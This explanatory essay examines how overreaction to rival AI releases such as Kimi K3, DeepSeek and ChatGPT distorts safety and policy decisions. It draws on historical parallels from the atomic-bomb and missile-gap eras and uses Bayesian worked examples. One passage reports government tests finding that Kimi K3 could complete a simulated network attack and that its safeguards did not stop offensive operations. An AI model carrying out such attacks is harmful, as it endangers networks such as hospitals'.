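# How overreaction to rival AI releases distorts safety and policy decisions

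## What counts as an overreaction to a rival's release

When a rival releases an unexpectedly strong AI model, developers, investors and governments tend to react within days, while thorough testing takes weeks. A recent case is Kimi K3, a language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. The next day, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the lead was gone, based mainly on rankings by Arena, a service where people compare models' answers blind. On July 23, two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published test results for the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest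 American models reached 28.5.

These results can both be right, because Kimi K3 came first in Arena's test of code for web pages, while the two governments ran preliminary tests of hacking. Observers also disagree about whether the headline went too far. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind.

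### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Models can lose this status quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which Kimi K3 beat in Arena's broader text ranking, had been the company's flagship until June. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The developer cannot recall the parameters after releasing them, and users can remove any safeguards the developer built in.

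The capability gap is the difference in what two developers' best models can do, measured in test scores or in months. A follower is six months behind if the leader already had an equally good model six months before the follower's release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If progress speeds up, a six-month gap represents a larger difference in capability than before, so a follower can reduce its lag in months without getting closer in capability.

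A safety framework is a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts. Most such measures remain voluntary, and a company can loosen a voluntary rule when it is in a hurry.

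Race pressure is the incentive a developer or state has to go faster because it believes a rival is close or ahead. An exaggerated report of a rival's progress therefore creates as much race pressure as an accurate one if people believe it. Race pressure can lead to what Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom, in which competition drives actors to cut safety precautions step by step, but a developer can feel the pressure without cutting precautions.

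### Judging by the evidence of the time

An overreaction is a change in belief, price or policy that is larger than the evidence available at the time supported. *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* (De Bondt and Thaler, 1985) points out that the word makes sense only in comparison with some idea of the right reaction. For beliefs, the paper takes that standard from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

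Whether someone overreacted or underreacted depends on the evidence available at the time, not on how events turned out. Someone who panics over thin evidence has overreacted even if they turn out to be right. The political scientist Kaufmann (2004) applied a similar standard in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One sign of threat inflation, in his account, is a claim that disinterested experts would find implausible. His case against the Bush administration rests on information that existed before the war and was enough to refute nearly all of the administration's claims, rather than on the later failure to find weapons.

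The same approach settles part of the argument about Kimi K3 even without the July 23 results. Moonshot's own announcement put the model's overall performance behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' release-day report, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), included a warning that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model did real work. On that evidence, a reader could fairly conclude that the gap had narrowed, but not that it had been "erased".

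### What a release leaves unknown

Training cost figures usually come from the developer. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that shook markets in January 2025, said it trained its model for under $6 million on about 2,000 chips, as a speaker for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. Even a truthful figure can mislead. According to thezvi, people compared the computing cost of one DeepSeek model with the entire budgets of American companies, which cover many other expenses.

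Outsiders often cannot check what chips a developer used, either. This matters for export controls, the government rules that require a licence to send chips, software or models abroad. If a developer trained on a few weak chips, the controls may have failed to hold it back. If it had a hidden stock of strong ones, the problem may be enforcement. Rush Doshi described analysts who split along these lines while the facts were still unknown, in *DeepSeek*, a collection of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations (Froman, 2025).

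A model's results on tests its developer did not choose can look very different from the results the developer publishes. Moonshot ran all of its published benchmarks for Kimi K3 at the model's maximum effort setting, which tends to use many more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than similar tests of the American models do. A model may also have seen test questions during training, a problem called data contamination, which inflates scores. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 got about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%, according to the news site The Decoder. Outsiders could not inspect the model's parameters for the first eleven days after its release, because Moonshot had promised them only for July 27.

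Rivals' unreleased work is the hardest thing to see. OpenAI and Anthropic were already building successors when Kimi K3 came out. Release timing also distorts comparisons. A follower looks slightly further behind each day it releases nothing, and then the gap shrinks all at once when it releases a model, so a gap measured that day is near its smallest. But missing information can also make the leader look further ahead than it is, because early users may not yet know how to get the best out of the follower's unfamiliar model, and the follower may also be holding back something better.

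### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the gap is under three months. This is generous to the follower, since Epoch AI's count had no gap below four months. A new model then matches the leaders on tests that its developer chose. The probability of such a match is 0.9 if the gap is under three months and still 0.5 if it is longer, because a developer can publish only the scores that favour its model.

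Out of 1,000 cases like this, 200 have a small gap, and 180 of those produce a match. The other 800 have a large gap, and 400 of them produce a match as well. The reader is looking at one of 580 matches, of which 180 come from a small gap:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 31%

A second reader starts from the same 20% but forgets who picked the tests, and assumes that a model far behind would match the leaders only one time in ten:

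(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

Both readers apply Bayes' rule correctly. Their estimates differ by 38 percentage points only because they assign different probabilities to a model well behind the leaders producing the same announcement. To justify 69%, the first reader would need further evidence that is five times as likely if the gap is small as if it is large. Good scores on several independent tests might be enough.

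Experiments suggest a second source of error. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two states was true. Participants read too much into weak signals, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and too little into strong ones. The switch came at signals that are right 64% of the time. The match in the example (0.9 against 0.5) has that strength, so people who knew its strength would get it roughly right. The second reader goes wrong earlier, in judging how strong the evidence is. The finding about strong signals may matter more in practice, because if it carries over to AI news, a careful government test that appears a week after the headlines will move opinion less than it should.

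### From beliefs to prices and actions

A share price overreacts when it moves more than the change in the company's prospects justifies. Suppose a chipmaker's shares are worth 100 if the gap is large and 50 if it is small. At a 20% chance of a small gap, they should trade at 90. The first reader would mark them down by about 6% after the release, and the second by about 27%. A fall in price therefore doesn't prove overreaction, because even a modest change of belief can justify a visible fall.

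A later recovery in share prices is weaker evidence of an earlier overreaction than it may seem. De Bondt and Thaler found that groups of 35 stocks with the worst returns over three years went on to beat the market by 19.6% on average over the next three, which they took as a sign that investors had been too pessimistic. *Measuring Abnormal Performance* (1991) sets out the main objection, which other economists had raised. When a company's shares collapse, its debt grows relative to the value of its equity, so the shares become riskier and investors demand a higher return for holding them. Prices may also recover because of fresh news. It is therefore better to judge a fall by what investors could have known on the day.

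Actions need their own standard because they have costs. Policy researchers call a measure an overreaction when its costs exceed its benefits, and an underreaction when it is weaker than the risk warrants. *Incomplete assessments* (Bavli, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to Covid-19 policy. To avoid hindsight, the costs and benefits must be those a decision-maker could expect at the time. Suppose a measure costs 20 and prevents a loss of 50, but only if the gap is small. It is worth taking once the chance of a small gap passes 40%, so the second reader adopts it and the first does not. If the same measure would prevent a loss of 200, the threshold drops to 10%, and both readers should adopt it and should have done so before the release. A low-cost precaution against a grave loss can therefore be justified even if an exaggerated headline prompted it.

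### Proportionate responses, underreaction and opportunism

A strong response to a real advance is not an overreaction, even when the model trails its rivals. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model that the two governments compared it with. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and only four publicly released models, all closed-weight, had done so in earlier tests. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. A government that strengthened its cyber defences that week would have been responding to what the model could do, which matters far more to the security of a hospital's network than how far the model trails the American leaders.

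People who worry about alarm pay less attention to underreaction. In the worked example, the reader who dismisses the announcement as marketing and stays at 20% underreacts. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early risks locking in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Reviewers who look for only one of these errors tend to find only that one. Bavli and colleagues examined 25 retrospective articles on Covid-19 policy in a leading medical journal and found that less than 1% of the text dealt with harm from the measures themselves. A review of AI policy that counted only the harm from losing a lead would likewise miss the harm from measures taken to keep it.

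Opportunism is using a release to argue for what one already wanted, and it need not involve any mistake about the model. Kaufmann concluded that senior officials had settled on their Iraq policy first and then picked intelligence for its political usefulness. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* makes a broader point, that leaders may overreact deliberately to please the public or appear informed. In AI, thezvi lists people who welcome each strong Chinese model because it helps them argue against regulation or for removing safeguards. He has firm views on both questions, and motives are hard to prove from outside. It is fairer to check whether a person's conclusion ever changes with the evidence. Someone who wanted looser export controls when Chinese models were weak, and wants them now because Chinese models are strong, has not learned much from the release. Their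 argument may still be good, but it needs support other than the release.

### Markets, governments and companies

Reactions to a release affect safety work through markets, governments and companies. A strong, cheap rival threatens the prices that leading developers can charge and the valuations that fund their data centres. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) raised the comparison with DeepSeek a day after Kimi K3 appeared. Investors worried about losses may press a developer to release sooner. Governments face a choice that Axios described the same week. Safety rules could slow American developers while China speeds up, but looser oversight raises the risk of a dangerous release. Companies affect safety most directly because they decide when to release a model, how long to test it and which safeguards to keep. After DeepSeek's success in 2025,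 other developers brought forward some of their models and features, according to thezvi.

Whether a reaction was excessive is a separate question from how much each channel harms safety work. A share price can fall much too far without causing any tests to be shortened, while a mild and well-founded worry about a rival can lead a company to drop a test. Some reactions add to safety work. For example, within a week of Kimi K3's release, two governments had jointly tested it and published their findings.

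## The German bomb, Sputnik and the missile gap, 1939–1961

Between 1939 and 1961, Americans overestimated a rival's progress on a new weapon three times. They believed that Nazi Germany was ahead in the race for an atomic bomb, then that the Soviet Union was building a huge fleet of long-range bombers, and finally that it would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) calls the responses to the German bomb and the Soviet missiles "mistaken sprints", but adds that not every mistaken sprint is dangerous. Some of the fears were reasonable on the evidence of the time.

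### The German bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom, in December 1938, and Germany began a formal uranium research programme in April 1939. In 1940 its armies captured a large stock of uranium in Belgium and, in Norway, the world's largest plant for heavy water, a material used in some reactors. By October 1940 the physicist Werner Heisenberg was running reactor experiments comparable to Enrico Fermi's in New York, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. Many scientists thought Germany might be up to two years ahead. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) explains that, knowing nothing to the contrary, they assumed the best German scientists had all of German industry behind them.

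In fact the German work had stalled. In January 1941 a physicist's miscalculation led the Germans to rule out graphite, a cheaper alternative to heavy water, and by mid-1941 they doubted that any nuclear weapon was feasible. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a large programme because his advisers expected it to take three or four years. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts Germany's wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, one two-hundredth of what the country spent on the V-2 rocket, and concludes that a German bomb programme never started. The historian Mark Walker thinks the scientists did as much as they could with what they had, which Popp and colleagues sharply dispute. Both sides agree that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

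The Allies were slow to learn that Germany would not get a bomb. British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), but they made little effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they were told. In late November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American intelligence team that followed the advancing armies across Europe, found strong evidence at the University of Strasbourg that the German programme had not got beyond research and development. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, still thought the danger remained because Germany had taken about 1,200 tons of uranium ore from Belgium. He was not satisfied until his men found most of it in a salt mine in the spring of 1945.

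Work on the American bomb continued regardless. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944 because he no longer had a reason to be there. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the colleagues who stayed most often cited scientific curiosity about whether their calculations would come true. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The project also had a new rival in the Soviet Union. At a dinner in March 1944, before the Strasbourg discovery, Groves had remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

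Starting the Manhattan Project was probably not an overreaction. Belfield and Ruhl say the scientists were right to push for it in 1942, given how little they knew, and Popp and colleagues find that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive programme by mid-1940. After November 1944, however, fear of Germany could no longer justify the work, and its leaders needed other reasons, such as the war with Japan. With better intelligence in 1942, the United States might not have started the project. That might have freed resources worth 0.4% of American output in 1944 and perhaps delayed the Soviet bomb, since Soviet spies would have had no American bomb secrets to steal.

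After overrating Germany's progress toward a bomb, American experts soon underrated the Soviet Union's. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, almost four years before they expected it, as Houghton notes in a University of Maryland dissertation.

### The bomber gap

On July 13, 1955, American attachés watched an air show in Moscow and counted 28 Bisons, new Soviet jet bombers that seemed able to reach the United States. Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the period, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprints a book chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how analysts used the count.

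Air Force analysts first assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many bombers as they had shown. They worked out the Moscow factory's floor space from captured German aerial photographs, and assumed that the factory ran two shifts and that a second one would follow. They also applied a "learning curve", the American aircraft industry's rule for how quickly output rises with practice. The resulting National Intelligence Estimate of 1956, a joint forecast by the American intelligence agencies, said that the Soviets could have 500 such bombers within four or five years. The Air Force at one point predicted 600 to 800.

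In July 1956, photographs from a U-2, a secret American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters, seemed to confirm the trend. They showed 30 Bisons at a single airfield, and analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases. But those 30 were the entire fleet, and the other bases had none. The Soviets built only 93 Bisons before they closed the production lines in 1963. Some analysts later suspected that the planes at the air show had flown past the stands twice, though according to Kaplan nobody has confirmed it.

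The forecast also rested on an assumption about what the Soviets wanted. American targeting studies had found that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to attack the cities and bases they were thought to be targeting. The production forecast gave the same number, so analysts treated each figure as support for the other, although neither was based on a count of actual planes.

CIA economists found the mistake in the official bomber forecast by reading the numbers painted on the planes' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making planes in batches of five, while the forecast assumed batches of ten. The smaller batches halved the estimated output and undermined the forecast's assumptions about shifts, learning and a second factory. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh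 the other evidence. That was a fair objection in principle, but the other evidence consisted largely of assumptions. The two sides were still arguing when the Soviets launched Sputnik in the autumn of 1957.

### Sputnik

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another. On October 4 it used a rocket of the same type to put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The launch confirmed that the Soviets had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States, but not how many they could build or how quickly they could fire one in a war. The rocket was a clumsy weapon. According to Bird and Bird, it needed so much ground equipment that the Soviets deployed it at only one operational site.

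According to the CIA's *Sputnik* (2017), the launch stunned the American public and press but not the government. In two estimates before October 1957, the agency had discussed when the Soviets might orbit a satellite. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley quote President Eisenhower's staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, who recalled that Eisenhower did not see the satellite itself as a threat. Eisenhower cared more about what it revealed about Soviet long-range missiles, which had already worried him for three or four years. He was calmer than the public because he learned less from the launch.

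Eisenhower also saw an advantage in Sputnik. He wanted spy satellites that could watch for a surprise attack, but no precedent allowed one country to fly over another, even in space. The Soviets set that precedent by sending Sputnik around the world, and Education Week (2007) reports that Eisenhower was pleased.

The phrase "Sputnik moment" comes from this episode and describes a rival's success that jolts a country into trying to catch up. Live Science's *What Exactly Is a 'Sputnik Moment'?* reports that President Barack Obama and Senator John Kerry used it to argue for investment in areas such as clean energy, where they thought other countries were pulling ahead. Commentators applied it to DeepSeek in 2025.

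### The missile gap

In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. The expected shortfall became known as the missile gap. Kaplan found no solid evidence behind the forecast. When the bomber estimate collapsed, Air Force analysts had in effect replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500, which let everyone keep believing that the Soviets were preparing to attack.

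By the summer of 1958 American radar and other sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed about 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, so six tests were inconsistent with the forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests, and took the matter to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force who was preparing to run for president. A committee from several agencies looked for the missing tests and found none. The forecast was wrong, but the CIA took months to accept this, partly because it had no other forecast to replace it.

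The Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missiles, since a large Soviet force was the best argument for a large American one. Officers at its Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed visitors charts of missiles supposedly hidden in barns and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they preferred low estimates. Their forecasts came closest to the truth, but many officials dismissed them as self-interested. These officials also remembered that the Navy's head of intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

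Analysts outside government had even less chance of noticing the error. RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, tested its conclusions by asking what would happen if the Soviets attacked with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. Its staff thought this margin was generous. After 1958, however, they no longer received the joint estimates, so they did not know that some agencies were forecasting 50.

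Soviet leaders encouraged the American overestimates. From 1957 they claimed far more progress in producing missiles than they had made, and tight secrecy kept foreigners from checking. Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". That seems about right for the first forecasts, but "reasonable" is harder to defend for the later ones, because by then the expected tests had repeatedly failed to appear.

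#### The Gaither Committee and the 1960 election

The Gaither Committee, a panel of outside advisers, reported to Eisenhower in late 1957. It was mainly concerned that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. It backed measures that included spreading the bombers over more bases, keeping some in the air and putting others in hardened underground shelters. Air Force leaders carried out the first two, which, Kaplan points out, also strengthened their case for more planes. They resisted the shelters, which might have cost $10 billion or more and would have diverted money from offence to defence. Dispersing the bombers made some sense even if the Soviets had few missiles, so it is easier to justify than a build-up that made sense only if they had hundreds.

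Senator John F. Kennedy was speaking of a "missile gap" by August 1958, and he made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Military leaders and the CIA's director briefed him in July 1960, but he kept repeating the charge, and historians still disagree about how much he knew. Democrats in Congress mostly heard the Air Force's figures and did not know how widely the agencies' estimates differed. When officials told them that there would be no gap, they thought the officials were either foolish or lying.

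Eisenhower could not easily correct them. His knowledge came partly from U-2 flights that violated Soviet airspace and from a secret radar in Turkey, and he told nobody in Congress about either. When Symington visited him in August 1958, he could only reply that the senator's sources did not know everything. The photographs had not settled the matter, because the planes had not covered most of the possible missile sites. Eisenhower had another reason to doubt the missile gap. He had asked Goodpaster what had become of the earlier bomber gap, and Goodpaster reported that it had rested on production assumptions that proved false, which anyone with access to the old estimates could have checked.

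#### What the satellites found

In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Later missions showed that many suspected missile sites were empty or barely begun. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By then President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that any gap was in America's favour.

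The agencies rewrote their forecast that September, in a document now public as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The table compares the new forecast with those of a year earlier, as recorded in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to fire | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
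|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The true number in 1961 was four. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst whom Belfield and Ruhl quote, remembered the September estimate as giving that figure, against about 40 American missiles. The document is more cautious and gives a range. The lower figure allowed for a few launchers at the test range and perhaps one other site. The upper figure allowed for sites missed by the satellites, which had good coverage of little more than half of the most likely areas. Even so, the new range did not overlap with any forecast from the year before. The Air Force still dissented, though it had cut its own figure for 1961 by three-quarters.

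But part of the threat was real. The same document gave a figure of 250 to 300 launchers for Soviet medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, and the new evidence strongly supported that figure. People in London or Bonn had good reason to fear Soviet missiles in 1961, whatever the balance with the United States.

### Costs and lasting gains

After Sputnik and the Soviet ICBM test, the United States started or sped up about a dozen nuclear attack programmes at the same time. Belfield and Ruhl argue that this rush made the age of the ICBM arrive sooner, leaving a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. The Soviets had been working on long-range rockets since the 1940s, so that age would have come anyway, but perhaps later. President Lyndon Johnson, who had pressed the Eisenhower administration on missiles as a senator, said in 1967 that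 satellites had shown the old guesses to be far off and that the country had built things it did not need.

The reaction to Sputnik also brought large gains. The think tank CSIS credits it with the creation of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds military research; the space agency NASA; and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which put billions of dollars into schools and universities. Most of these would have been worth having whether the Soviets had four missiles or 400, but extra American missiles were worth much less if the gap was imaginary. Alarm may have helped secure funding for both, which makes it hard to call the reaction as a whole a success or a mistake.

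### From missiles to AI models

The clearest difference between the missile gap and a dispute over an AI model is how soon outsiders can check the claims. Nearly four years passed between the forecast of 500 missiles and the estimate that ended the argument, which depended on a new kind of satellite. US officials also had no Soviet missile to test, so they could not measure how long one took to fuel. The first government tests of Kimi K3 took a week.

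Belfield and Ruhl nevertheless suggest that software may be harder to verify than traditional weapons. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake an advance in AI, drawing others into costly attempts to match it. This worry applies mainly to what outsiders cannot test, such as unreleased models and a developer's stock of chips. Analysts still have to infer these from partial evidence, much as the Air Force did from factory floor space.

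Other features of the Cold War cases apply more directly to AI. A developer that picks its own benchmarks decides what outsiders see, as the Soviets did at their air show. Secrecy can also prevent the side that is ahead from showing its lead. An American company with a stronger model in development may know that a public comparison understates its lead but have commercial or security reasons not to say so. Eisenhower was in a similar position in 1958, and his assurances persuaded few critics because he could not show them the evidence.

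## AlphaGo and ChatGPT, 2016–2024

Two AI systems alarmed rivals well before DeepSeek did. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017, and many commentators credit it with prompting China's national AI strategy. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, led Google to rush to develop a response. Eighteen months later, OpenAI was rushing to compete with Google.

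### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

Go has too many possible games for a computer to check them all. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, designed AlphaGo to search only promising moves, which it chose using neural networks trained on human games and games against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean master, 4–1, about a decade earlier than many experts had expected. In May 2017 a stronger version beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of the match, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017).

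On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Two weeks later, an article on the website of CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, called AlphaGo a second Sputnik, this time a wake-up call for China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularized the idea in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which notes that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo. The South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* also describes the match as a Sputnik-like moment that spurred a state-directed effort to catch up.

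Much of this rests on a single New York Times report, which cited two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. Quartz, CNAS and Axios all relied on that report. The professors were well placed to know, but in Quartz's summary they said only that the Go defeats "played a role" in China's ambitions, which is a weaker claim than that the defeats caused the plan.

The dates help to test the stronger claim.

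| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council issues its "Internet+" policy, which covers AI among other fields |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | The Chinese government publishes a three-year AI plan to carry out the 2015 policy |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes an American AI research strategy |
| March 2017 | China's science minister says that a national AI plan is on the way |
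| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 8, 2017 | The State Council completes the plan |
| July 20, 2017 | The State Council publishes it |

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have started China's 2017 AI plan. His last game against AlphaGo was only six weeks before the completion date in the translated text of the State Council's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). Experts from across the bureaucracy drafted the plan, according to *AI Policy and China*, a review by the translation project DigiChina, and the science minister had announced it before the match. Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible influence, since it came 16 months before the plan, but the government was already interested in AI by then. CSET's translation of the May 2016 *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* opens by citing a 2015 policy, which predates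 both matches. Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

Specialists on China offered other explanations at the time. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo et al., 2017) contains a translation of the plan and three analyses of it, none of which mentions AlphaGo. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and policy, saw the plan as a product of central planning, "not a moonshot". In his view, it was a long list of goals, such as containing the healthcare costs of an ageing population, and included some passages only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the science ministry was driving the plan because the ministry was losing influence, and noted that the plan gave it a new AI office. Elsa Kania put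 more weight on international competition, which is closer to the Sputnik story. In a separate study of Chinese military AI that November, she found that AlphaGo had impressed the country's strategists.

Official statements do little to settle whether AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol prompted the plan. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), the vice minister of science, Wang Zhigang, presented it as part of China's innovation strategy, but a Chinese official was unlikely to credit a humiliating defeat. The most defensible reading is that the match made leaders pay more attention to a policy that was already under way. The White House strategy of October 2016 may have had the same effect.

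China's plan promised more money and central coordination, but there is no sign that China dropped any safety step to achieve them. The plan also called for laws, ethical norms and safety supervision, which Triolo and Webster considered unusually farsighted. Some of the overreaction may have been American. Axios described the plan in a headline as a declaration of "AI war", although the plan itself stated that China lagged in chips and had not produced major original results in AI. Creemers warned readers against treating the plan merely as a ploy for world domination.

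### ChatGPT and Google's code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free chat page. Its model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had finished training early that year, and developers could already pay to use similar models. OpenAI had trained this version to hold a conversation, partly by having people rank its answers, so using it took no special skill. About a million people signed up within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS later estimated it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

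Google had demonstrated a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. Its engineers therefore learned little about the capability gap from ChatGPT, but the release showed executives how many people wanted such a product, which was a good reason to rethink a business plan. Google's search business brought in $149 billion a year, and Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, an extract from a New York Times report, describes ChatGPT as perhaps the first notable threat to that business in decades.

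Managers at Google declared a "code red" in December 2022 and moved teams onto AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, returned to review the company's AI strategy. Three years after Google's code red, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared one at his company when Google's Gemini models surged, Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

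The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) gives the most detailed account of the change. On a Friday shortly before Christmas, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told four employees to redo a product safety presentation they had spent weeks preparing. In the previous nine days, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had decided to ready a set of AI products immediately. Walker now had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to set aside their usual caution.

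Google also proposed a "green lane" to speed up its process for assessing and reducing potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), which also describes staff at Meta urging their company to approve AI products faster. Ars Technica's *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight* adds that Google was considering whether to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of another New York Times report, says that two of Google's reviewers tried to stop the launch of its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023 because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and that Google released it anyway.

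There is good evidence that rivalry caused Google's change of plan, which came within weeks of ChatGPT's release and which insiders linked to it. The effect on safety is harder to establish. The reports do not say how long reviews took before and after the code red, so nobody outside Google can tell how much time the green lane saved. Google's earlier caution was also partly commercial. Executives told staff that December that a company of Google's size had more to lose from wrong answers than a start-up did, so some of the caution it gave up may have protected its reputation more than its users. Google also kept some limits, opening Bard first to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain and labelling it an experiment.

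### The Bard demonstration and Alphabet's shares

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, a day before Microsoft was due to present its own chatbot. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, shortly before Google held a presentation in Paris that disappointed many viewers. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 8% that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

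The mistake suggests haste, since checking one sentence about astronomy would have taken minutes. Some Google employees also called the announcement rushed on an internal message board. But the mistake was weak evidence about Google's technology, because all chatbots of the time made factual errors, and Microsoft's demonstration also contained several.

Suppose Alphabet would be worth a third less if rivals' chatbots took a large part of its search business. To justify an 8% fall in the share price, the probability of that outcome would have had to rise by about 24 percentage points in a day. A wrong answer in an advertisement could not support such a large change, though investors were also reacting to the Paris event and Microsoft's launch. The shares had risen by more than 4% the day before, so part of the fall only reversed that gain.

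### Microsoft's Bing launch

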